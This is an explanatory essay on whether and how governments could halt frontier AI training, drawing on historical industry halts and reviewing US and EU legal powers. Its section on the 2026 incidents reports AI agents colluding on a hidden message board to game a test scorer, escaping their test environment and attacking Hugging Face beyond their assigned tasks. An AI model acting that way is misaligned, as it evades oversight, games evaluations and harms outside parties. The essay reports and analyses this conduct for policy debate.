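# How halting frontier AI training differs from halting a physical industry

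## What does a government do when it halts an industry, and what would it be halting in AI?

A halt is an order or agreement that stops an activity within days or weeks, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Governments have halted factories, mines, flights and shops, usually during a war or an epidemic. Some researchers have recently proposed halting frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the technical, legal and institutional means of halting on demand an "Off Switch". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that favours a halt, but they aim this part of their argument at people who don't favour one. They say humanity should at least be able to stop, whether or not it ever decides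 to.

For some physical industries governments plainly have had such a switch. Four American cases show what it consisted of.

### Four halts of physical work

In January 1918 Harry Garfield, head of the US government's wartime Fuel Administration, closed the factories east of the Mississippi for five days and then on Mondays for ten weeks, exempting food producers (Omaha Daily Bee, *Garfield Closes Factories East Mississippi River*, 1918). The country had coal, but much of it sat in jammed rail yards while more than a hundred ships waited in port for fuel. Garfield reasoned that the yards would clear only if factories stopped making things to ship (Johnson, *The Wilsonians As War Managers*, 1977). The order's effects were plain to see, as half a million industrial workers in the New York area stayed at home and the city's streets went dark.

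The US government halted car production in 1942 because it wanted the plants for war work. President Roosevelt had called for 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks that year, and officials concluded that industry could deliver them only if many peacetime factories converted, according to *Victory* (1942), the Office for Emergency Management's official weekly bulletin. On 20 January Donald Nelson, head of the new War Production Board, ordered car makers to stop building passenger cars and light trucks on 1 February regardless of existing contracts, according to *War Industries* (1942), a wire report in the Ashburton Guardian. Production ran slightly past the deadline. Ford's last V-8 left the line on 10 February, according to the date on a photograph in The Henry Ford's *Workers Celebrate Last Ford V-8 Car Made for the Duration*, and *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, a history-education page, puts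 the end of all production at 22 February. Crews then broke the old machines out of the floors with jackhammers and installed new ones, leaving little doubt that the lines had stopped.

Gold mining comes closest to a plain prohibition. According to McKinney's *Order L-208* (2018), it was the only American industry that the government ordered to close in the Second World War; elsewhere the War Production Board banned the manufacture of particular goods. The board needed copper, but the copper mines were short of workers and machinery, and gold did not help the war effort. Its Order L-208, issued on 8 October 1942, gave gold mines seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to stop everything except upkeep. Small mines could keep operating at a low rate. Owners had to keep records and open them to inspectors, and wilful violators risked a fine, prison or the loss of access to controlled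 materials. The board revoked the order on 30 June 1945. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had regulated the mines without taking possession of them.

The COVID-19 closures of 2020 were broader and looser. On 19 March Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, used the state's emergency-management law to shut the premises of every business that was not "life-sustaining", in order to slow the spread of the virus. Other governors issued similar orders that month. Police and neighbours could easily see whether premises were open. But the order allowed people to work from home, and much office work continued there.

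Both orders stopped the work but largely failed in their purpose, which was to get ships fuelled and copper mined. New York's dockworkers normally fuelled twelve ships a day and managed 15.4 during Garfield's shutdown, and Johnson judges the order needlessly radical for so small a gain. By McKinney's account, perhaps no more than a hundred of the gold miners moved to strategic mines and stayed over a year. This record counts less against an AI halt than it might seem to, because people who want one want to stop the training itself. But gaps in an AI halt could do more damage. Garfield granted about a thousand exemptions and the War Production Board spared the small gold mines, and neither decision could undo the whole effort, whereas one AI developer who carried on in secret might build the very model that everyone else had stopped building.

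### What a halt needs

Five requirements stand out from these cases. Someone else might divide them differently, but all five were present, in some degree, each time.

A government that halts an industry needs a reason that people accept. Garfield's remedy outraged the press, and the New York *World* called it the greatest disaster to hit the country in the war. But the coal shortage was much harder to dispute, because crowds were pushing past police to raid coal cars, and 263 New Yorkers had died of pneumonia in one week of December.

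The government also needs a legal power, preferably one it already holds. Congress had authorised the Fuel Administration in 1917, and the War Production Board drew on a 1940 defence statute and its amendments. An official who already had the power could act before opponents could stop him. The Senate voted 57 to 19 to delay Garfield's order by five days, but according to Johnson, its messenger reached Garfield minutes after he had signed.

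To halt an industry, a government needs a target that officials can find and that stays where it is. A gold mine is the extreme case because its owner cannot move the ore, and a car plant is almost as hard to move. When governments closed premises during COVID, restaurants stopped operating, but the closures barely affected programmers, who could work elsewhere.

Political backing also mattered. Garfield cleared his order with President Wilson beforehand, and opposition weakened once the public knew that the president supported it. The gold order was nearly much milder. After a stormy meeting with mine owners on 1 October 1942, War Production Board officials were ready to allow six months for closing. The next day the undersecretary of war demanded immediate closure, and on 6 October Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell repeated the demand in terms that others in the room remembered as "almost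 an ultimatum". McKinney also writes that when the politics turned against the order, thirty senators asked the board in May 1943 to rescind it, but it stayed in force for two more years.

Finally, someone must be able to tell that the work has stopped. This was easy to see when factories closed, but for the mines the board also required records, reports and inspections.

### How a frontier model is made and run

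A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. The weights start as random values, and training is the computation that adjusts them.

The first and usually longest continuous stage is pretraining. Software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software works out how to shift every weight slightly so that the true continuation would have scored higher. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A common rule of thumb for the total work, for a model that uses all its weights on every token, is

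operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text, which is smaller than the largest recent efforts, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A single advanced AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 1,400 years. Twenty thousand of them, sharing the work perfectly, would need 26 days. This is why frontier developers train in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips with heavy power and cooling equipment. They join the chips with very fast links because the chips must constantly exchange their corrections to the weights. Barnett and Scher also say that frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change.

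Developers then post-train the model by training it further on examples of good answers, or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model to produce the attempts, so the chips' workload during a good part of post-training resembles that of ordinary use.

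Training produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and one copy needs a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. The same chips can usually do both training and inference.

### Four things an order might stop

People who speak of halting AI may mean a ban on training, on public access, on a company's internal use of its own models, or on building data centres. These four bans would leave very different activities running. Each has a rough counterpart in the United States in 1942.

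An order to halt training stops developers from producing new weights but leaves existing models in use, much as the February order to the car makers left existing cars on the road. Its drafters would have to decide whether it covers only pretraining or post-training as well, since post-training can make an old model considerably more capable.

An order against public access stops a company from selling or releasing a model, but the company can still train the next one. The US government did the equivalent with cars when it froze sales on 1 January 1942. Carmakers could still build cars under a quota through January, according to an issue of the Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* from that month.

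Internal use is easier to overlook because customers don't see it. A developer that has withdrawn a model from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments, including ones toward its successor. Restricting the use of existing models would resemble wartime petrol and tyre rationing, which limited what people did with cars they already owned.

A ban on building data centres caps future computing power but doesn't affect existing capacity. Gold mines were in a similar position for much of 1942. By March, priority rules had cut them off from new machinery, but they kept digging with what they had until Order L-208 closed them in the autumn. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider a moratorium earlier in the supply chain, on making new AI chips. They think rival states could easily verify it, because the chips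 are made in a few dozen highly advanced plants that are costly, large and fragile.

The same paper sorts government powers by what the chips are doing, into restrictions on training, post-training and inference. It counts both public access and internal use as inference, but an order has to treat them separately because they affect different people and leave different evidence. Barnett and colleagues also argue that if a dangerous model already exists, rules on training matter less and the authorities have to control inference. For any proposed or actual halt, including the 2026 order against models built by the frontier company Anthropic, the question is therefore which of four activities it stops: training, post-training, public access or internal use.

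### What AI training lacks, and when that matters

Set against the five requirements, a halt on training looks harder than a halt on mining, though by no means equally so on each.

With AI, the accepted reason for a halt is the most obvious weakness. The catastrophe that advocates of a halt fear has not happened, whereas in 1918 people's homes were already cold, and even groundings of aircraft and the 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling followed accidents. The legal power is also weaker because a company needs no licence to begin a training run, so officials have no permit to suspend and must find other authority to act.

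A data centre is about as hard to move as a car plant, but other parts of what a government would be halting can leave the country. Model weights fit on a drive, researchers can move abroad, and a developer can rent chips in another country.

Political backing may be the largest difference. In 1942 the War Department wanted the gold mines shut, whereas officials who invoke national security over AI usually do so to argue for continuing. One of the four futures that Barnett and Scher describe is a US government project that races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide.

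The last difference is that a halt in AI training is harder to observe. When developers stop training, their chips can keep running in the same halls and on the same power supply, serving customers or doing something else. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to periodic inspections that count the chips in a data centre. But they give mechanisms built into the chips to monitor or restrict what they compute their lowest grade for readiness, which is reserved for ideas without even a functional prototype.

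Listing these differences doesn't show that the analogy fails, because any two cases differ in endless ways. A difference can defeat the analogy only if the old halt depended on the feature that AI lacks. We can test this by imagining the old case without that feature. If the halt would have failed, its success is little evidence about AI, unless something else in AI can do the same job. If the halt would have succeeded anyway, the difference is harmless. Some differences will even make AI easier to halt. The War Production Board had to reach gold mines scattered across the West and Alaska, whereas only a few companies train frontier models.

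When car production stopped in 1942, the country had a stockpile of about 520,000 new vehicles, and by April 1944 rationed sales had reduced it to 30,000, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. Cars grew scarce because the only way to get another was to build it. A company can copy an existing AI model in minutes, so the car halt gives no reason to expect that a training halt would make existing models scarce. Their owners could run more copies than before. But copying doesn't affect whether a government can prevent the making of new, more capable models, because a model has to be trained before anyone can copy it.

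## Can a halt be justified before a disaster has happened?

The worst harms people fear from AI, such as a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a biological weapon, are still forecasts. When governments have halted something because it was dangerous, they have usually acted after it hurt people. Two American cases show how much visible harm contributed to the decision to act, and one also shows that even a disaster may not be enough to bring about a halt.

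### Two halts that followed deaths

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 more. Three days later Daniel Elwell, acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded the MAX. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), allowed planes already in the air to land but not to take off again, and an airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate.

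Elwell grounded the planes without claiming to know why they had crashed. He cited wreckage and satellite tracking data that suggested "the possibility of a shared cause". Regulators in dozens of countries had acted before him, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), and by that Wednesday Boeing itself was recommending a suspension of all 371 aircraft, as the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019) reported. On 18 November 2020, FAA administrator Steve Dickson signed an order ending the grounding. Under the terms of the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022), airlines then had to correct the design, retrain pilots and carry out maintenance before flying passengers.

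The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 Max suggests that governments may not act on even a good forecast. A risk assessment that the agency completed on 3 December 2018, after the first crash, predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a 4,800-jet fleet if nobody fixed the suspected flaw, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). That works out at one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying. FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson later told Congress that the agency had thought an emergency directive, issued to airlines within days of the first crash, was enough without grounding the planes, as Aerospace America reported. Few forecasts are likely to be better grounded than this one, which the agency's own staff made about a specific flaw in a machine that the agency licensed. Yet the FAA grounded the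 plane only after a second crash killed another 157 people. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the forecasting process, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

A halt can be justified before anyone has died. In 2013, the FAA grounded the new Boeing 787 after batteries caught fire, although no one had been killed. The fires did, however, leave physical damage that investigators could photograph.

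The drilling halt followed an explosion that killed eleven workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Oil was still pouring from the broken pipe on 28 May when Ken Salazar, the secretary of the interior, suspended deepwater drilling for six months. His department ordered work to stop on 33 wells that already had permits and stopped considering new permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined the suit. Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium on 22 June in his *Order and Reasons* (2010).

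Feldman accepted that the disaster was terrible but objected to the reasoning that led from it to the ban. US law lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and its decision. Salazar's department had written in general terms that deep water was riskier. It hadn't discussed what irreparable harm would justify a suspension, or worked out how long its new safety measures would take to install. It drew the line at 500 feet of water, although the draft that outside experts reviewed had drawn it at 1,000. Worse, the department claimed that seven experts picked by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket moratorium, which the department had added after they finished their review.

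The two sides also presented very different harms to the judge. The companies had already lost contracts, and in its injunction the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2010) found that they would suffer immediate and irreparable damage, including the loss of long-standing crews. The government could point to the oil in the Gulf, but the moratorium could not stop that leak. It could only prevent blowouts on other rigs, and those were hypothetical. Any order against AI training issued before a disaster would meet the same imbalance, and the government would have no existing damage to point to.

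The ruling deserves limited weight because it was one trial judge's preliminary decision. Salazar replaced the moratorium with a new one in July, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit then declined to decide whether the injunction was correct. Feldman held the department in contempt over the replacement, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011), but the appeals court later reversed him.

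Even so, the case is a fair guide to what a judge would ask about an AI halt. The drilling statute allowed a suspension for a "threat" of serious harm, so Feldman accepted forecasts in principle but objected to inferring from one rig that all the others were dangerous. That inference was easier to justify for the MAX because the jets were nearly identical. AI falls between the two cases. Two copies of a model are the same file and therefore more alike than any two aircraft, but rival companies' models differ, as rigs do. A government that halted every frontier developer would have to explain why a danger it foresaw from one company's model also applied to the rest, and why the halt should last ninety days rather than thirty.

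The wartime orders avoided these problems because they responded to scarcity. Officials could count the ships waiting for fuel in 1918 and the workers missing from copper mines in 1942, so nobody had to predict an accident. COVID is a mixed case, since Pennsylvania's governor closed businesses a day after the state reported its first death from the virus, but largely because of what the virus was expected to do next. Scientists have also paused their own research without any accident. These precedents show that a government can halt an industry without a disaster in that industry, but they offer less support for a halt based on a danger that hasn't yet appeared anywhere.

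### What "imminent hazard" asks for

American safety law lets officials act before anyone is hurt. If a federal mine inspector finds a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it, the inspector must order miners out. Workplace inspectors apply a similar test, but their agency has to ask a court for the order. The law on transporting hazardous materials defines an imminent hazard as a condition that presents a substantial likelihood of death, serious illness, severe injury or comparable damage before a formal proceeding to reduce the risk could be completed. The wording varies by statute, but officials generally need to show that an existing condition creates a real likelihood of grave harm, and that the harm could occur before the ordinary process finishes.

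None of this requires an accident, and an "imminent" threat need not hurt people right away. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, the Supreme Court said that the threat must be present now but its effects may come later.

If a statute of this kind covered AI training, its timing requirement would probably be the easiest to meet, because writing a federal rule often takes more than a year and some forecasts put serious AI harm sooner than that. The requirement of an existing condition would be harder to meet. A mine inspector can point to a cracked roof, but a training run may be dangerous only because of a model that doesn't exist until the run is well advanced. Officials would have to rely on what earlier models had done and how quickly new ones were improving. A "substantial likelihood" of harm would be the hardest to show, since informed people's estimates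 of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### When would a 90-day halt pay for itself?

Some advocates answer that the probability of disaster needn't be high if the loss would be big enough. One, quoted in Common Dreams, says that "even a 5% chance" of a released bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy is too great a risk. The arithmetic behind such arguments is simple, but they usually leave out one of the numbers it requires.

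Let *p* be the probability that AI development on its present course ends in catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *C* the cost of a 90-day halt. The missing number is *r*, the share of the risk that the halt actually removes. The halt is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

so the break-even probability is *C* / (*r* × *L*).

All the figures below are invented. Suppose a halt costs $60 billion in delayed products and idle staff, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and ninety days of extra safety work would remove a tenth of the risk. The halt breaks even if the probability of catastrophe without it is 6%, which is $60 billion divided by $1 trillion (a tenth of $10 trillion). If the halt removed all of the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.6%. The table keeps the halt's cost at $60 billion and varies the other two numbers.

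| Loss in a catastrophe | Halt removes 1% of the risk | Halt removes 10% | Halt removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | never pays | never pays | 40% |
| $10 trillion | 60% | 6% | 1.2% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.012% |

The bottom row is several years of world output, a crude stand-in for near-extinction. Someone who takes that row seriously will favour a halt at almost any probability, while someone who expects nothing worse than a very expensive cyberattack will rarely favour one. The cost of the halt matters much less than either *L* or *r*, although industry lobbyists would probably focus on it.

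Of the two, *r* gets too little attention. If everyone spends a pause waiting, it removes little risk, because the same model arrives ninety days later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, *r* has risen since 2023, though we still know little about what ninety days would achieve, because his claim is about a year or two.

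An agency or court could accept every step of this calculation and still reject the order. A probability of 0.06% may be enough for the halt to break even, but it is not a substantial likelihood. A judge also cannot check the value of *p*. If one expert says 20% and another says 0.01%, an agency that picks a figure between them has not made a finding of fact, which is what Feldman looked for in the drilling case.

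Courts do reason about probabilities, however. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld limits on lead in petrol and accepted that a smaller chance of a greater harm can endanger the public as much as a larger chance of a smaller one. In effect, the court was weighing expected harm. But the Environmental Protection Agency had medical evidence about lead and went through ordinary rule-making. Four years later the Supreme Court threw out a strict workplace limit on benzene because the government hadn't first shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The plurality opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well count as significant and that one in a billion plainly would not. Together, the two cases suggest that a low probability of harm can justify a restriction if there is evidence for that probability. Repeated tests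 in which models behaved dangerously might be enough, but a survey of experts' guesses probably wouldn't be.

### Waiting may mean waiting too long

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, doubts that governments can wait for an accident to settle the argument over halting AI training, as defenders of waiting usually suggest. After the second 737 MAX crash, the rest of the fleet could be grounded until Boeing had fixed it. But an AI model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, so once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, a government has to control far more hardware than before. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because its owner may be unable to prove to other governments that no copy survives. Better methods also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each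 year on the estimates he cites. Because nobody may be able to recognise the point of no return when it comes, Barnett recommends acting early and conservatively.

Barnett argues mainly for preserving the ability to halt, for example by tracking chips, which he thinks would cost relatively little today. The argument is weaker as a case for halting now. If no one can recognise the point of no return, no one can say it is near, and the same reasoning would have supported a halt in 2023 or 2019.

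The sceptic's best reply is that a forecast can justify almost anything. If the possible loss is large enough, the formula justifies a halt at any probability above zero, and justifies renewing it ninety days later. Someone who thinks a halt carries a 5% chance of handing an authoritarian government a decisive lead can also use the same "too great a risk" sentence to argue for speeding up. Amodei, who wants to slow down, also warns that not building AI could place it in authoritarian hands.

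Neither argument refutes the other. The sceptic has shown that a number alone doesn't justify a halt, but not that officials must wait until people have died. Forecasters can at least name a mechanism and a date, and say what observation would count against their forecast. Governments could also agree beforehand on what would trigger a halt. Some bills in Congress attempt this, but governments have not yet agreed. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that it remains "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown of AI would be justified.

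### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Before then, opponents of a halt could say that nothing had happened yet. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, as did three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research.

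The details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of models that carry out tasks on their own) on a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 shared an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Much of this was about how to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Their written reasoning shows that they joined despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. Early reports said they were stealing the answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. The attack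 wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know.

The investigators acknowledge limits to their account. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the enormous transcripts, and did not examine earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove confidential material, though the investigators say they flagged any important removal.

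According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model chiefly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. The harm came from internal use, which an order against public access would not have covered. An order against training would have helped only if it had come before OpenAI trained the prototype.

Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Amodei calls the other incidents, including those at his own company, less severe than the attack on Hugging Face, but he thinks every frontier developer should act as if that attack had happened to it.

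Amodei regards the Hugging Face attack as a serious warning, although he writes that no one was hurt and that "the economic damage was minimal". He argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe, and that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His view calls for some caution because he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, although he counts his own company's incidents as part of the same problem. He also says that the slower pace he wants "does not mean halting model training".

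Public opinion was more open to a halt. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a *Politico* poll of 2,064 US adults from 13–15 September. Asked to choose, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it almost certain. Support for a pause differed moderately by party, at 58% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% among Donald Trump's voters. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters preferred to continue.

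Poll results depend heavily on the wording. A poll published the same week found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). It is also hard to tell how much the July attack changed opinion, because Amodei's essay had appeared only days before the *Politico* poll, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned in public, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives. Many people were worried before these events. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, completed on 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. An accident is politically useful if it makes people care about a risk they already believe in, and these polls don't clearly show that the summer's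 incidents did so.

### Do they count as a trigger?

The incidents justify a narrow order. They resemble the battery fires on the Boeing 787, which hurt no one but exposed a fault that regulators had to act on. Part of the forecast has now happened, since agents built by a leading company have attacked an outsider that nobody told them to attack. An official with the right legal power could reasonably have stopped OpenAI from running that prototype, or stopped every company from running such tests on machines that could reach the internet.

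They are much weaker support for halting all frontier training. The case for that also depends on the other half of Amodei's argument, which is a forecast that models will soon be far more capable and no better behaved. The forecast is respectable. It includes a mechanism and a date, so people will be able to check it by September 2027. But a judge like Feldman would ask why failures in testing justified a ban on training when better-isolated tests were an obvious alternative, and the government would need a good answer.

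AI therefore differs from the industries that governments have halted for safety in that it has not had a disaster. The FAA had its forecast in December 2018, but it's hard to believe that it would have grounded the MAX the following March without the second crash. A near miss can create some of the same pressure to act if the people in power recognize it as a near miss. In mid-September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump was still dismissing warnings that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

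## How can a government stop training that needs no licence?

Officials can act before a disaster much more easily if the activity already needs their permission. On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. No accident had happened, but the commission had learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty, and it no longer trusted them to run the plant safely. Neither reactor restarted until 1989, after the company had replaced its top managers and the commission had approved a plan for running the plant differently.

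### How a licence works as an off switch

American law forbids anyone to run a power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The licence carries conditions, such as keeping a qualified operator at the controls, and an operator who sleeps on duty clearly breaks them. The commission stations inspectors at the plants and can demand their records. It can also suspend a licence through a routine, settled procedure. An urgent order takes effect at once, and the company can contest it afterwards. Officials had all of this in place in 1987 before they had any reason to use it.

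A licence also changes what officials have to prove. The company running Peach Bottom had to assure the commission that it would operate the plant safely, and it could no longer do so because operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission didn't need to estimate the chance of a meltdown. If AI developers held licences on similar terms, a regulator could stop a company whose agents kept escaping from their tests without first deciding whether the probability of catastrophe was 20% or 0.01%.

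Licensing works best against a single company with a bad record. Judge Feldman blocked Ken Salazar's 2010 moratorium on deepwater drilling, even though the wells had permits, because the government had inferred from one rig that all the others were dangerous. Licensing would probably make it easy to stop one careless AI developer, but only somewhat easier to stop all of them.

### What a data centre needs permission for

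Nobody can suspend a training licence today, because none exists. A company that builds a data centre needs permits, but they concern the site rather than the computing done there. The local authority approves the land use and construction, and a state or county agency issues an air permit for the diesel generators and any gas turbines. The utility has to agree to connect the site to the grid, and some places require further approvals for water or noise. An inspector checking any of these may not learn whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. If a developer rents its chips, the data centre's owner holds the permits.

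Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines in Memphis to power a data centre, and after complaints about pollution the county health department granted a permit for fifteen of them in July 2025. The department could have refused the permit on grounds of air quality, and the loss of power might have slowed training, but fear of the model would not have been a proper reason to refuse. Courts can reject an official reason they think is a pretext, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 when the Commerce Department tried to add a citizenship question to the census.

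The lack of a licence does not rule out a comparison with older halts, because the factories that Garfield closed in 1918 and the car plants stopped in 1942 had no federal operating licences either. Officials used powers over fuel to close the factories and powers over materials to stop the car plants. A licence is the most convenient power for a government to hold in advance, but it can use others.

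### What American officials could use now

In a memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the legal research institute LawAI examined whether the government could track and license frontier AI without new legislation. Its short answer was "no". Several existing laws do apply to parts of frontier AI development.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest modern equivalent of the powers that closed the gold mines. It lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and make companies put certain contracts first for national defence, a term Congress has broadened to cover many civilian emergencies. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory allocate chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or order the others to put other work ahead of dangerous models. That would resemble the 1942 priority rules that kept new machinery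 from the gold mines. But LawAI thinks this unlikely and calls it an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the act. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during COVID the government used the act to increase production of masks and ventilators. The act is also temporary, and when LawAI wrote, it had been renewed only until September 2025.

Two lesser parts of the Defense Production Act apply more directly to training. One is the power to gather information, which President Biden used in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and who held the model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The other protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president has approved for national defence. Frontier developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on a set pace for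 larger training runs, without fearing that a court would treat them as a cartel. Such an agreement would not bind a company that declined to join.

Emergency economic powers are narrower than they look. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. In January 2024 the Commerce Department relied on this law when it proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Government lawyers who read the law broadly could find a foreign interest almost anywhere, since frontier companies have foreign investors and buy chips made in Taiwan. It would be harder to argue that the threat is foreign when an American company is training the model in Texas.

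Export controls can hinder some training inside the United States. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies may not send abroad, or to certain countries, without a licence, and it can notify a single company by letter that a particular action needs one. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a strict order could keep many of a developer's own researchers away from a model. In June 2026, the government used an export-control letter against models built by Anthropic. But a company that trains at home with American staff isn't exporting anything. The rules also generally exempt software that its owner has published without restrictions, so they do little to control models whose weights anyone can download freely.

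A president could try to order a halt without a licensing law, but the courts might block the order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which has guided courts ever since, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered a similar seizure power in 1947 and left it out of the law.

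A presidential order to stop AI training without authorization from Congress would today fall somewhere in the uncertain middle category of Justice Jackson's framework. It could fall into the lowest category if Congress debated a shutdown power and voted it down. The order might still last a while, since Truman's government held the steel mills for most of the eight weeks before it lost in court. A halt that needed only a few weeks could achieve its purpose before a court declared it unlawful, which gives both companies and safety advocates a reason to want clearer law.

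### What Europe can do

The European Union has more formal power than the United States. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, so officials may learn of a training run before it finishes.

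Whether these powers cover an unreleased model is disputed. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. Companies can naturally read this as covering a prototype like the one OpenAI was testing in July. Lawyers who read the exemption more narrowly can point out that it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that the act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. The narrower reading seems stronger for incidents like July's, because an agent inside another company's live systems is operating in real-world conditions.

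The European Commission's remedies matter less for a halt because they concern the European market. The Commission could threaten to shut a company's products out of Europe unless the company changed how it trained its next model, and a company with many European customers would take that seriously. But the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run on another continent.

### Testing by agreement

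In the United States, the Trump administration chose voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers of covered models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, a summary by the law firm Akin.

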